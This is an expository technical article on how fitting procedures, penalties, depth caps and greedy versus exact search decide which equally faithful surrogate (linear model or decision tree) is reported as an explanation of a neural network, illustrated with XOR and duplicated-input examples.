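# How fitting procedures and regularizers choose which surrogate explanation of a neural network is reported

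## What fidelity measures and what it leaves undecided

A neural network turns inputs into outputs through layers of simple arithmetic, using weights learned in training. Even a small network has more weights than a person can usefully read, so researchers often fit a simpler model, called a surrogate, to imitate all or part of the network, and read the surrogate as an explanation of what it imitates. A surrogate can be a short decision tree, a list of rules or a weighted sum of the inputs.

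The natural test of a surrogate is whether it matches the network's answers, but many quite different surrogates can pass this test equally well. Which one the analyst reports depends partly on the fitting procedure and partly on which result the analyst finds convincing.

### Agreement on a stated set of inputs

Fidelity is how closely a surrogate's outputs agree with the network's on a stated set of inputs. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* introduced TREPAN, an algorithm that feeds inputs to a trained network, records the outputs and grows a decision tree to reproduce them. They defined fidelity as the percentage of test examples on which the tree and the network give the same classification, and distinguished it from accuracy, the percentage that a model classifies correctly. On a heart-disease dataset, the tree agreed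 with its network on 94.1% of test examples, while the network was 84.5% accurate and the tree 81.8%. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) calls the same notion faithfulness.

A general formula, close to the one in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, takes an average over inputs:

$$\text{fidelity}(g) = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\ell(g(x), f(x))\big]$$

Here $f$ is the network, $g$ the surrogate, $D$ the distribution of inputs, and $\ell$ a loss between 0 (full agreement) and 1. If $\ell$ is 1 for every mismatch and 0 otherwise, the formula gives Craven and Shavlik's percentage as a fraction. For numerical outputs, analysts often instead use $R^2$, the share of the variance in the network's output that the surrogate reproduces. With the correct answer in place of $f(x)$, the formula measures the surrogate's accuracy.

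The formula depends on $D$, so a fidelity score has no definite meaning unless the set of inputs is stated. Inputs that $D$ never produces do not affect the average, so a surrogate can be very wrong about them and still have high fidelity. Two surrogates are equally faithful when they have the same fidelity, within a stated tolerance, on the same inputs.

The formula also contains only outputs, so it does not measure mechanistic faithfulness, the stronger property of matching the network's intermediate steps as well. For example, a network might first compute $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$, then subtract the second from the first. Its output is $2x_2$ for every input, so the surrogate "double $x_2$" has perfect fidelity even though the network uses $x_1$ to compute both intermediate values.

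### A network that doubles one input

A simpler network shows how little fidelity can determine. It ignores the first of its two inputs and directly doubles the second, so $f(x) = 2x_2$. In all the available data $x_1$ equals $x_2$, as when a table records one quantity in two columns. An analyst who doesn't know the formula fits a linear surrogate $g(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$.

The two inputs are equal in every row of the data. When both equal $t$, the surrogate outputs $(w_1 + w_2)t$ and the network outputs $2t$, so the outputs match on all rows exactly when $w_1 + w_2 = 2$. This is one equation in two unknowns, so a line of surrogates satisfies it.

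| Weights $(w_1, w_2)$ | What a reader would conclude | Output at (3, 3) | Output at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | the network uses only $x_2$ | 6 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | the network uses only $x_1$ | 6 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | both inputs count equally | 6 | 1 |
| (3, −1) | $x_1$ raises the output, $x_2$ lowers it | 6 | 3 |
| The network itself | | 6 | 0 |

Only (0, 2) describes the network correctly. The surrogate (2, 0) gives weight to $x_1$, which the network never uses, and (3, −1) also gives $x_2$ a negative weight when its effect is positive. All four surrogates have perfect fidelity on the data, and they would still have it after a million more rows with $x_1 = x_2$.

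An input with $x_1 \neq x_2$ breaks the tie. For any surrogate on the line, $w_2 - 2 = -w_1$, and therefore

$$g(x) - f(x) = w_1x_1 + (w_2 - 2)x_2 = w_1(x_1 - x_2).$$

The second factor is zero throughout the data, so the error is zero there for any $w_1$. Away from the data, the error is zero only if $w_1 = 0$. A single query at (1, 0) distinguishes surrogates with different values of $w_1$, because the network outputs 0 there and each surrogate outputs its own $w_1$.

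If the two inputs never differ, any surrogate on the line will do for predicting the network's output on more data of the same kind. The choice matters when somebody uses the surrogate to say which input the network uses, or to predict what will happen when one column breaks and the other doesn't. Querying the network on unusual inputs can separate the surrogates, but training did not constrain the network's behaviour there, so the answers may be odd. Some procedures query such inputs anyway. TREPAN, for example, makes up extra inputs by drawing each feature from a model of that feature's own distribution. Craven and Shavlik did this to get enough examples to choose good splits deep in the tree, but on the data above most draws would have $x_1 \neq x_2$, so they would also separate the surrogates.

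The problem also arises when the inputs are highly correlated but not exact copies. Parikh (2026), in *Why are there many equally good models?*, gives a closely related example, a regression on two predictors with a correlation of about 0.99, where models that rely mainly on either predictor have almost the same error. If the network's two inputs have a correlation of 0.99 (and are both scaled to mean 0 and variance 1), a surrogate on the line has fidelity $R^2 = 1 - 0.005\,w_1^2$. That is 1 for (0, 2), 0.995 for (1, 1), 0.98 for (2, 0) and 0.955 for (3, −1). The correct surrogate, (0, 2), is now the unique best one, but a tolerance of 0.01 still admits (1, 1), and a tolerance of 0.03 also admits (2, 0).

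### Many surrogates of one network, or many networks

Statisticians met this situation long before, when fitting models to datasets rather than to networks. Breiman (2001) named it the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which four people give very different accounts of one incident. His simplest example is a linear regression limited to five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and usually many of them give an error within 1% of the lowest. Breiman wrote out three illustrative equations with five variables each, and only one variable appears in more than one equation. He also trained a small neural net 100 times on the same three-dimensional data, from different random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

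The term "Rashomon set" came later; D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, credits it to Fisher and colleagues. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define it as all models in a class whose loss on the training data is within a tolerance $\theta$ of the lowest. For surrogates the definition needs one change, which is to measure loss against the network's outputs and not against recorded outcomes:

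$$R(\theta) = \{\, g \in G : L(g) \le L(\hat g) + \theta \,\}, \qquad L(g) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\ell(g(x), f(x))\big]$$

$G$ is the class of allowed surrogates, and $\hat g$ is the best of them. In the running example with exact copies and $\theta = 0$, $R$ is the line $w_1 + w_2 = 2$.

The change looks small and is easy to overlook, because most of the Rashomon literature counts trained models that fit one dataset. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) reviews 80 papers on the subject and defines multiplicity as a difference in behaviour between two models of similar performance. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (Bensmail, 2025) is a clear example. Bensmail fitted 10,000 logistic regressions that tell tumours from normal tissue, varying only the strength of the penalty on the weights and the split between training and test patients. Strongly and weakly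 penalised models differed by 0.21 percentage points in mean accuracy. The gene HMGCS2 was among the 50 most important genes in 73 of 100 splits for the strongly penalised models, but in none for the weakly penalised ones.

Both gene lists may be correct explanations of their models, since the two groups of regressions weight the genes differently. In the running example, this would be like retraining the network and getting one that computes $2x_1$, for which (2, 0) would be the right surrogate. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) concludes that in this setting even a perfectly faithful explanation accounts for one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set. The problem is different with one fixed network, because there is a fact about what that network computes, and several surrogates with the same fidelity disagree about it.

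SHAP divides a model's prediction among the input features, usually using random samples. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much its explanations disagree between retrained models and between reruns on one model. They varied either the seed (the number that fixes a procedure's random choices) for training the model or the seed for SHAP's background sample, the rows from which it fills in features that it treats as absent. Disagreement between retrained models was generally larger on small datasets, and disagreement between reruns of SHAP on one model was larger on big ones. In their opening example, two runs on the same credit classifier and the same applicant produced top-three lists with no feature in common. Explanations can therefore vary even when the model is fixed, but this is a milder problem than the line of tied surrogates, because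 once the analyst has fixed how to treat absent features, there is one correct set of SHAP values, and the reruns are noisy estimates of it.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, restates Breiman's conclusion that a modeller who faces many equally good models cannot determine which of them generated the data. Surrogates have one advantage over Breiman's regressions, because the analyst has the network that generated the data and can run it on new inputs.

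How much that helps depends on the cause of the multiplicity, which Parikh classifies as statistical, structural or procedural. Statistical multiplicity comes from finite samples and noise, and more data reduces it. Structural multiplicity, which Parikh attributes to non-convex objectives (loss surfaces with several separate low points) and unobserved variables, remains no matter how much data of the same type is collected. Procedural multiplicity comes from optimizers that stop short of the best model and from the modeller's deliberate restrictions on the class of models.

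Parikh wrote about models of data, but the division carries over to surrogates fairly well. The statistical part should be small, because a network's outputs usually contain no noise and the analyst can collect as many as the computing budget allows. Duplicated inputs are not on Parikh's list of structural causes, but they behave like one because only a different kind of data or an added assumption can break the tie. The procedural part is probably the largest for surrogates in practice. Parikh notes that a restricted class tends to leave a plateau of similar approximations if it excludes the true model, but can shrink the Rashomon set if it includes the true model and drops poor alternatives. A surrogate is meant to be simpler than the network, so its class normally excludes the network, and one should expect near-ties. Querying the network on more inputs doesn't remove them, since no member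 of the class is exactly right.

### What settles the tie

Most fitting procedures add something to the loss. In general form they look for

$$\hat g = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; L(g) + \lambda\, C(g)$$

where $C(g)$ measures the surrogate's complexity and $\lambda$ sets how much complexity costs. The added term is a regularizer, or penalty: it charges for size, weight or activity, for instance for the leaves of a tree or the squared weights of a linear model. Among surrogates with the same loss, $C$ does all the ranking, and a very small $\lambda$ is enough for that. In the running example a faint charge on squared weights leads to (1, 1), or as near to it as makes no difference. A large $\lambda$ has a further effect, because the procedure then gives up fidelity to get a simpler surrogate.

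The same formula applies to surrogates for a network's internals. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a network's internal activations, the numbers its hidden units produce, as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Its usual measure of complexity is L0, the average number of features active on one input. A transcoder is a sparse model that predicts a layer's output from that layer's input. The features of a per-layer transcoder help predict the output of only one layer, while those of a cross-layer transcoder also help predict the outputs of later layers.

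The penalty in the objective is only part of what selects the surrogate. Inductive bias is the broader term for whatever makes a fitting procedure return one model rather than another that fits equally well, and it includes the model class $G$. For the same network, an analyst who allows only linear surrogates will report weights, and one who allows only trees will report thresholds.

The search method also affects which surrogate is reported, because finding the true minimum often takes too much computation. Many procedures instead use greedy search, which builds a model in steps, choosing the best immediate step each time and never revising it. The starting point can change the result too. In the running example, plain gradient descent never changes the difference between $w_1$ and $w_2$, so the starting weights determine which of the tied surrogates it returns.

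The analyst also influences the result by choosing the surrogate class, the penalty and $\lambda$, and may run several fits and keep one. The explanation kept is likely to be plausible, meaning it matches what a reader expects or finds convincing, whether or not it is true of the network. Ganesh and colleagues sort developers' choices into intentional ones, made with an understanding of their effect, conventional ones, which follow habit or convenience, and arbitrary ones, such as the random seed. They add that real choices mix all three. An analyst might choose a linear surrogate on purpose, leave $\lambda$ at the software's default and never look at the seed. When surrogates tie on fidelity, each of these choices could change the reported explanation without changing the fidelity score.

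### What a high score can leave out

So far the surrogates have been tied. A separate weakness of fidelity shows up with a single surrogate and a good score. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, defines the linearity score of a network as the $R^2$ between its outputs and those of the best linear surrogate:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x) - g(x))^2\big]}{\operatorname{Var}(f(x))}$$

Eshbaugh writes this score as $\lambda(f)$, which is unrelated to the penalty strength $\lambda$. A score near 1 means that a weighted sum of the inputs, plus a constant, reproduces almost all the variation in the network's output. As a check, Eshbaugh trained a network on $y = x\sin(x)$ with a little noise, for $x$ between −4 and 4. The curve is symmetric about zero, so the best straight line through it is flat. The score was −0.01, although the network fitted the data with an $R^2$ of 0.98.

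On a dataset of medical insurance costs, the linear surrogate had a fidelity score of 0.92, which most people would call high. But it predicted the actual costs less accurately than a linear regression trained directly on the data. Measured against those costs, the surrogate had an $R^2$ of 0.67, compared with 0.78 for the regression and 0.87 for the network.

Least squares gives the best linear predictor of the costs on the data used for fitting, so no linear surrogate of any network can beat it there. Whatever makes the network better than a linear model must therefore lie in the 8% of output variance that the surrogate fails to reproduce. That 8% lowers the fidelity score only slightly, though it contains the main reason for using a network.

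The further drop from 0.78 to 0.67 is more suspect, because it may reflect this one network more than surrogates in general. If all the fits and scores use the same inputs, the drop equals the share of the network's own error that is linear in the inputs. That share would be 0.11 out of a total error of 0.13, so a weighted sum of the inputs could have corrected nearly all of the network's error, which is odd for a well-trained network. The equality need not hold exactly for scores on held-out data, and Eshbaugh gives no error bars for the dataset.

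Eshbaugh's last experiment used California house prices, with a network trained on the middle 80% of the income range. The linearity score was about 0.65 both in that range and among the top 10% of incomes. In the middle range the surrogate's typical error in predicting prices was 0.199 larger than the network's, and in the top tenth it was 0.086 smaller. The surrogate imitated the network about equally well in both ranges, so the difference came from how well the network itself predicted prices. This is not a fault if the aim is to explain the network, since a faithful surrogate should reproduce bad predictions as well as good ones. The insurance result is more of a problem, because there the surrogate omits something the network computes. A decision tree can represent thresholds and interactions that a weighted sum cannot, so the linear ceiling doesn't apply to it, but it can also reach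 the same fidelity in many more ways.

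## How depth limits and greedy splitting shape a tree surrogate

A decision tree sorts inputs by a chain of simple tests, such as whether a patient is under 50. Each test is a split, the first split is the root, and every chain ends in a leaf that holds an output. A standard fitting procedure can put a feature at the root that the network ignores and still produce a tree with perfect fidelity. People who read a tree as an explanation of a network therefore can't safely assume, as they usually do, that the network uses every feature in the tree or that the feature at the root is the most important.

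### Growing a tree from a network's outputs

The class that the network gives to each input takes the place of the label in an ordinary dataset. All the inputs begin in one node, and the procedure scores every available split of that node by how well it separates the network's classes. A common score uses Gini impurity. If the network gives class $k$ to a share $p_k$ of the inputs at a node, the node's impurity is

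$$G = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2.$$

This is 0 when all the inputs at the node have the same class. With two classes it is highest, at 0.5, when they are evenly mixed. A split that sends $n_L$ of the node's $n$ inputs to the left and $n_R$ to the right has the gain

$$\text{gain} = G - \frac{n_L}{n}\,G_L - \frac{n_R}{n}\,G_R.$$

For instance, if a node holds five inputs from each of two classes, a split that puts four of one class and one of the other in each new node lowers the impurity from 0.5 to 0.32, a gain of 0.18. The procedure makes the split with the largest gain, then repeats this at each new node. It stops at a node when all the inputs there have the same class or when the tree reaches a size limit. That node becomes a leaf, which outputs the majority class.

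The gain measures only the immediate effect of a split. A split that separates nothing by itself but would make a perfect second split possible scores zero. Because the search is greedy, it never revisits earlier splits.

TREPAN, the algorithm of Craven and Shavlik, follows the same outline but grows the tree in a different order. Standard algorithms of the time finished one branch before they began the next. TREPAN always expands the node with the largest value of

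$$f(n) = \text{reach}(n) \times \big(1 - \text{fidelity}(n)\big),$$

where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at node $n$, and fidelity is the estimated agreement between tree and network on those inputs. The product is the share of all inputs that arrive at $n$ and get a different answer from the network's. A node with a reach of 40% and a fidelity of 0.9 scores 0.04, while a node with a reach of 10% and a fidelity of 0.5 scores 0.05, so TREPAN expands the smaller node first.

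Craven and Shavlik limited the tree to 15 internal nodes (nodes with a split) to keep it readable. Under such a limit, the order in which nodes are split determines which parts of the network's behaviour the tree shows in detail. The order would make no difference if every branch grew to completion. The rule for choosing the next node selects the one with the most disagreement with the network left to remove, without checking whether any available split would remove it.

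TREPAN also stops early at nodes that are nearly pure. It makes a node a leaf once its queries to the network show, with about 95% confidence, that at least 95% of the inputs reaching the node have the same class. The trees averaged between 9 and 12 internal nodes on the four datasets, so this test must often have ended growth before the limit did. Fidelity on held-out examples was 95.9% for congressional voting records and 92.4% for protein-coding DNA, but only 85.7% for promoters, another DNA task, which also had the smallest trees. That is low for trees whose leaves mostly passed a 95% test. One possible reason is that TREPAN runs the test on generated inputs, with each feature drawn separately, and these may not resemble real DNA sequences.

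### Depth caps, leaf penalties and pruning

A depth cap of $d$ allows up to $2^d$ leaves, but the path to each leaf tests at most $d$ features, so the tree cannot fully represent an interaction among more than $d$ features. In the extreme case of parity, a network outputs 1 when an odd number of its $k$ binary inputs are 1. If all input combinations are equally common, any tree with a depth below $k$ has a fidelity of exactly 50%, because each leaf leaves at least one input untested, and flipping that input reverses the output.

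A leaf penalty instead uses the number of leaves as the complexity term $C(g)$, so an extra leaf lowers the objective only if it removes disagreement on more than a share $\lambda$ of all inputs.

Depth caps tend to remove long conditions, whereas leaf penalties tend to remove rare behaviour, even when that behaviour is all the network does. For example, if a network outputs 1 only when four binary inputs are all 1, the tree that reproduces it tests the inputs one after another and has five leaves and a depth of 4. A depth cap of 3 excludes this tree but allows bushier trees with eight leaves. A penalty of $\lambda$ per leaf does not depend on depth, but it can also exclude the tree. On uniform inputs, the network outputs 1 for only one combination in 16, so the four extra leaves together correct 1/16 of the inputs and improve the penalized score only if $4\lambda < 1/16$. When $\lambda$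 is above 1/64, or about 0.016, the best tree is a single leaf that always outputs 0 and has a fidelity of 94%.

Pruning starts from a large tree and cuts back branches that contribute too little. The scikit-learn library offers all of these controls in some form, but none is on by default, and the documentation of its *DecisionTreeClassifier* warns that the default settings lead to fully grown, unpruned trees. Like a leaf penalty, its pruning parameter sets a fixed penalty per leaf that is traded off against a better fit. However, pruning can only remove branches from the tree already grown. It keeps the root split unless it reduces the whole tree to a single leaf, so it cannot replace a bad root split with a better one.

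Shallow trees also hide evenly shared influence. For example, a network that outputs the majority vote of five binary inputs uses all five equally, but a tree of depth 2 has at most three splits, so it can name at most three of the inputs. On uniform inputs its fidelity is 69%, no better than that of a tree with one split. Here the kind of split matters more than the number. TREPAN allows "$m$-of-$n$" splits, which test whether at least $m$ of $n$ listed conditions hold, and the single split "at least 3 of these 5" reproduces the network perfectly. Such a split takes longer to read than an ordinary one, which is why Craven and Shavlik counted symbols as well as nodes. On the protein-coding task, TREPAN's trees averaged 10 internal nodes but 36 symbols.

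Even a shallow tree, though, can represent some interactions between inputs, which a weighted sum cannot. *LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) gives an example from an image network that labelled a picture "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 83%. Sokol and Flach divided the picture into 11 segments and queried the network with some of them covered. A linear surrogate gave its two largest weights, 0.4 and 0.3, to two adjacent segments. With only the first of these visible, the network's probability was still 77%, and uncovering the second raised it to just 81%, so the second segment adds little once the first is visible. A tree with two levels can represent this, which is one reason Sokol and Flach use shallow regression trees (which predict numbers instead of classes) as surrogates.

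The cap still limits what such a tree can show. In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on two-dimensional data in which one class forms a circle inside the other. They fitted trees to the network's outputs with no depth limit, with a cap of 4 and with a cap of 1. A tree with axis-parallel splits needs at least four thresholds to enclose a region, one for each side of a box. With a cap of 1 it can draw only one straight line, so a reader would wrongly conclude that the network separates the classes along one feature, when it uses both features to enclose one class.

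### A network that computes XOR

The depth limit alone causes the surrogate's errors in that example, because no tree of depth 1 could do better. In the next example, a small, perfectly faithful tree exists, but the greedy search doesn't find it.

The network has three binary inputs and computes $x_1$ XOR $x_2$, which is 1 when exactly one of the two is 1. It ignores $x_3$. All four combinations of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equally common, and $x_3$ happens to agree with the network's output 60% of the time. Forty inputs with these proportions look like this:

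| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Network's output | Inputs with $x_3 = 0$ | Inputs with $x_3 = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 4 |

The network outputs 1 for half of the inputs, so the impurity at the root is 0.5. Splitting on $x_1$ gives two groups of 20, each half ones and half zeros, so the impurity stays at 0.5 and the gain is zero. The same holds for $x_2$. Splitting on $x_3$ gives one group with 60% ones and another with 40%. Both have an impurity of $1 - 0.6^2 - 0.4^2 = 0.48$, so $x_3$ has a gain of 0.02 and the greedy search puts it at the root.

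Within each of the two groups, splitting on $x_1$ or $x_2$ again gives no gain. Whether the tree keeps growing depends on the minimum impurity decrease required for a split. In scikit-learn the default is 0, so a split with no gain qualifies. The tree then splits on $x_1$ or $x_2$ at the second level and on the other at the third, which makes every leaf pure. Any minimum between 0 and 0.02 would stop the tree after its first split, and the surrogate would be "copy $x_3$".

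| Procedure | Features used | Leaves | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, no depth cap (reaches depth 3) | $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$ | 8 | 100% |
| Greedy, depth capped at 2 | $x_3$ and $x_1$ or $x_2$ | 4 | 60% |
| Exact search, depth capped at 2 | $x_1$, $x_2$ | 4 | 100% |

The greedy tree capped at depth two has four leaves but makes the same predictions as a single split on $x_3$. The majority class is 1 in every leaf with $x_3 = 1$ and 0 in every leaf with $x_3 = 0$, so the second feature appears in the diagram but never changes the prediction. Limiting the number of leaves to four instead of the depth to two helps only a little. If the procedure always makes the split that reduces impurity most, its last split corrects one of the four groups, and the tree reaches a fidelity of 70%.

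A single query with $x_1 \neq x_2$ could separate the tied linear surrogates in the previous section, but no query can separate the two perfect trees, because both agree with the network on all eight possible inputs. Either tree can therefore be used for prediction. However, only the greedy tree includes $x_3$, and a reader who looked at its root would wrongly conclude that the network uses $x_3$. The reader would have to trace all eight paths to discover that $x_3$ makes no difference.

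The tree a penalty selects depends on the search. Suppose an exact search minimizes disagreement plus $\lambda$ per leaf. The objective is $4\lambda$ for the four-leaf XOR tree, $0.4 + 2\lambda$ for the single split on $x_3$, and $0.5 + \lambda$ for a single leaf. The search selects the XOR tree for every $\lambda$ below 1/6 and the single leaf above that, but never the split on $x_3$. Pruning the greedy tree can't produce the XOR tree, since $x_3$ is already at the root. If pruning uses disagreement, it keeps all eight leaves up to a penalty of about 0.067 per leaf, then only the split on $x_3$ up to 0.1, and a single leaf above that. scikit-learn adds up the impurity of the leaves instead, and with that measure the tree goes straight from eight leaves to one at a penalty of about 0.071.

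The correlation with $x_3$ needn't be strong for this to happen. If $x_3$ agrees with the output with probability $0.5 + \delta$, its gain is $2\delta^2$, which exceeds the zero gain of $x_1$ and $x_2$ for any nonzero $\delta$. It matters more that neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ has any effect on average. If the network computed $x_1$ AND $x_2$ instead, with $x_3$ still agreeing 60% of the time, $x_1$ would have a gain of 0.125 at the root and $x_3$ only 0.011, and the greedy search would find the right tree. Real networks probably lie between these cases, with features that have some effect alone and more in combination. Greedy search then tends to put features with a strong separate effect near the root and leave those that work mainly in combination for later splits, which a depth cap may remove.

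The choice of inputs also affects the first split, because TREPAN's made-up inputs would remove the correlation between $x_3$ and the output. All three features would then score close to zero at the root, and sampling noise would determine which one comes first. TREPAN next tries to extend that split into an $m$-of-$n$ split by adding one condition at a time. From $x_1$ it can move to "at least one of $x_1$ and $x_2$", which raises the score (gain ratio, based on entropy instead of Gini impurity) from 0 to 0.38. From $x_3$, adding either of the other features alone does not raise the score, so the score gives no basis for extending the split.

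The scikit-learn user guide *Decision Trees* lists XOR and parity among the concepts that are hard to learn because trees "do not express them easily". That is true of parity over many inputs, since a tree needs $2^k$ leaves to express parity over $k$ inputs. The explanation is wrong for two-input XOR, which needs only four leaves and is hard to learn because those leaves are hard to find. The guide covers this search problem separately, where it warns that greedy algorithms cannot guarantee the globally optimal tree.

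### When two splits score the same

After the root split in the XOR example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ tie at zero in both branches, and the procedure has to pick one. According to its current documentation, scikit-learn shuffles the features at every split, even when the analyst has asked for the best split and allowed all features. If several splits improve the score by exactly the same amount, it selects one at random, so the tree may vary from run to run. Setting the `random_state` parameter to an integer makes the result deterministic.

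A fixed `random_state` makes the tree repeatable, but the choice of tree is still arbitrary. In the XOR example there are four possible greedy trees, because each of the two branches can test either $x_1$ or $x_2$ first. This choice changes the feature importances. A common measure of importance adds up the falls in impurity from all the splits on a feature and divides by the total for all features. The last split on each path accounts for nearly all of that total, because it makes the leaves pure. If both branches test $x_1$ and then $x_2$, the importances are 0% for $x_1$, 96% for $x_2$ and 4% for $x_3$. If both test $x_2$ first, $x_1$ gets the 96%, and if the branches differ, $x_1$ and $x_2$ get 48% each. The network uses $x_1$ and $x_2$ in exactly the same way, so their importances should be equal, as they are only when the branches differ. Even then, $x_3$ gets 4% when it should get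 0%. The smaller exact tree does not solve the problem, since whichever input is at its root gets 0% and the other gets 100%.

Copied columns also produce ties. A linear surrogate could divide the weight between the two identical columns of the previous section, but each split in a tree can use only one of them, and every threshold on $x_1$ scores the same as that threshold on $x_2$. A tree with several splits may use both columns, in a pattern determined entirely by the random order.

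Refitting with a few different values of `random_state` is a quick way to find exact ties. It does not reveal near-ties, because the algorithm picks a split with a gain of 0.1200 over one with a gain of 0.1199 in every run.

### Searching all trees instead of one path

An exact method avoids the greedy step by searching for the tree that minimizes the overall objective, but the number of candidates makes this difficult. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, report more than $9 \times 10^{20}$ possible trees with at most four levels of splits on ten binary features. Finding the optimal tree is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every instance. In practice, exact methods rule out most candidates without examining them.

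GOSDT, which Lin and colleagues published in 2020, minimizes a penalized error, defined as the error plus $\lambda$ times the number of leaves. It builds partial trees in which some leaves are final and others may still split. The errors in the final leaves, plus $\lambda$ for each leaf so far, give a lower bound on the penalized error of any tree grown from the partial tree. If this bound exceeds the penalized error of the best complete tree, the search drops the partial tree and everything that could grow from it. In the XOR example with $\lambda = 0.05$, the best tree has a penalized error of 0.20. A partial tree that splits on $x_3$ and makes one side a final leaf already disagrees with the network on 20% of all inputs and has two leaves, so its bound is $0.20 + 2 \times 0.05 = 0.30$, and the search drops every tree that begins this way.

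*Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025) names DL8.5 and MurTree as other methods that optimize over trees directly. It also reduces a whole tree to a minimal logical formula, which would show that the two perfect XOR trees represent the same function.

Later work has mostly tried to make the search faster. *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) introduces SPLIT, which searches down to a chosen lookahead depth and trains greedy trees on the subproblems that remain. On a bike-rental dataset, GOSDT took about 1,000 seconds, SPLIT took about 10 with a similar penalized loss on test data, and a faster variant, LicketySPLIT, took about one second in most cases. For XOR, a search that tries every feature at the root and then continues greedily would find the four-leaf tree, because once $x_1$ is at the root, splitting on $x_2$ gives the largest possible gain.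 Parity of three inputs would need one more level of lookahead.

*Learning Sparse Decision Trees via Transformer Variational Auto-Encoders* (2026) compares a new tree learner with greedy trees and three optimization methods, GOSDT, DL8.5 and FLOW. These three methods accept only discretized features, so the candidate thresholds must be chosen before the search begins, and a tree can be optimal only among those that use these thresholds. In the comparison, each run of these methods was also limited to an hour, GOSDT's trees were capped at depth 5, and five values of $\lambda$ were tried. With exact search, the surrogate no longer depends on search order, but it still depends on the thresholds, the depth cap and $\lambda$.

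Even so, exact search gives the analyst a benchmark for a greedy tree. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, point out that greedy tree growing is a heuristic, and that known optima or bounds can be used to assess heuristic results, at least on smaller problems. In the XOR example, an analyst who sees only the capped greedy tree, with its fidelity of 60%, may conclude that no small tree can imitate the network. Exact search would find a tree with the same number of leaves that imitates it perfectly.

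### Enumerating the near-optimal trees

Other trees may be almost as good as the optimal one. Xin and colleagues modified GOSDT to return the full set of near-optimal trees, called the Rashomon set. Their algorithm, TreeFARMS, first finds the lowest objective value and sets a threshold a chosen percentage above it. It then repeats the search, discarding only partial trees whose lower bound on the objective exceeds the threshold. Xin and colleagues describe the result as the first complete enumeration of the Rashomon set for sparse decision trees on real datasets.

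Xin and colleagues fitted these trees to the labels recorded in each dataset, such as whether a person was arrested again within two years, and not to a network's outputs. With a tolerance of 10% (15% for the voting records), the sizes of the sets were roughly as follows, calculated from the reported run times and the number of trees found per second:

| Dataset | Examples | Binary features | $\lambda$ | Near-optimal trees |
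|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive Restaurant (coupon survey) | 1,417 | 15 | 0.01 | 440 million |
| Monk2 | 169 | 11 | 0.01 | 106 million |
| COMPAS (repeat offending) | 6,907 | 12 | 0.01 | 265,000 |
| FICO (credit risk) | 10,459 | 17 | 0.01 | 81,000 |
| Car Evaluation | 1,728 | 15 | 0.005 | 21,000 |
| Congressional Voting Records | 435 | 32 | 0.01 | 1 |

The counts are very sensitive to the settings. For COMPAS, halving $\lambda$ to 0.005 and widening the tolerance to 15% gives about $10^{12}$ trees, nearly four million times as many. In *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022), Mata, Kanamori and Arimura also found many good models of another kind, about 23,000 rule lists of at most three rules on the COMPAS labels.

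Many of the near-optimal trees differ in more than small details. In a separate analysis of Monk2, with $\lambda = 0.025$ and a tolerance of 20%, Xin and colleagues kept only the best tree for each set of features and compared the root splits. Two features were common at the root, but the roots still varied widely, and the ten best trees overall had diverse structures.

They also measured each feature's importance across the whole set of near-optimal trees. For each tree, they swapped a feature's values between the two halves of the data and divided the tree's loss after the swap by its loss before. This gave a range of importance for each feature. On the COMPAS data, features about prior offences were very important to some of the trees, but the lower ends of their ranges did not stand out in the same way. On survey data about whether people would accept a bar coupon, two features recording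 how often the person visits bars were the most important in all the near-optimal trees. An analyst can therefore report the bar-visit result with some confidence whichever tree the software returns, but a claim about prior offences may depend on the tree.

Refitting on resampled data, which many analysts would try first, finds very little of this variety. On Monk2, the set has more than 100 million members. Fitting greedy trees to random subsets of the data for the same 46 seconds found about nine of them on average. Fitting exact trees to random subsets found about 14.

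One network may have far fewer tree surrogates than these counts suggest. TreeFARMS needs only a column of labels, so it would run just as well on a network's outputs, but its tolerance is a percentage of the lowest objective value. When labels are noisy, that value is high. If it is 0.35, for instance, a tolerance of 10% is 0.035, enough for three extra leaves at $\lambda = 0.01$. In the XOR example the lowest value at that $\lambda$ is 0.04, and 10% of it is 0.004, less than the 0.01 penalty for one leaf. Only two trees qualify, one with $x_1$ at the root and one with $x_2$. The voting records may have a single tree for the same reason. One vote probably predicts party membership very well by itself, and Craven and Shavlik removed a feature from their version of the dataset to make the task harder. If no small tree can imitate a network closely, the lowest objective value would again be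 high, and many surrogates could qualify.

The set also leaves out some larger trees that are equally faithful, because its threshold applies to disagreement and size together. The eight-leaf XOR tree has perfect fidelity, but its objective value is $8\lambda$, twice that of the four-leaf tree, so including it would need a tolerance of 100%. An analyst who enumerates the near-optimal trees would therefore miss the tree that the greedy procedure returns by default.

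## How penalties and neighbourhoods shape a linear surrogate

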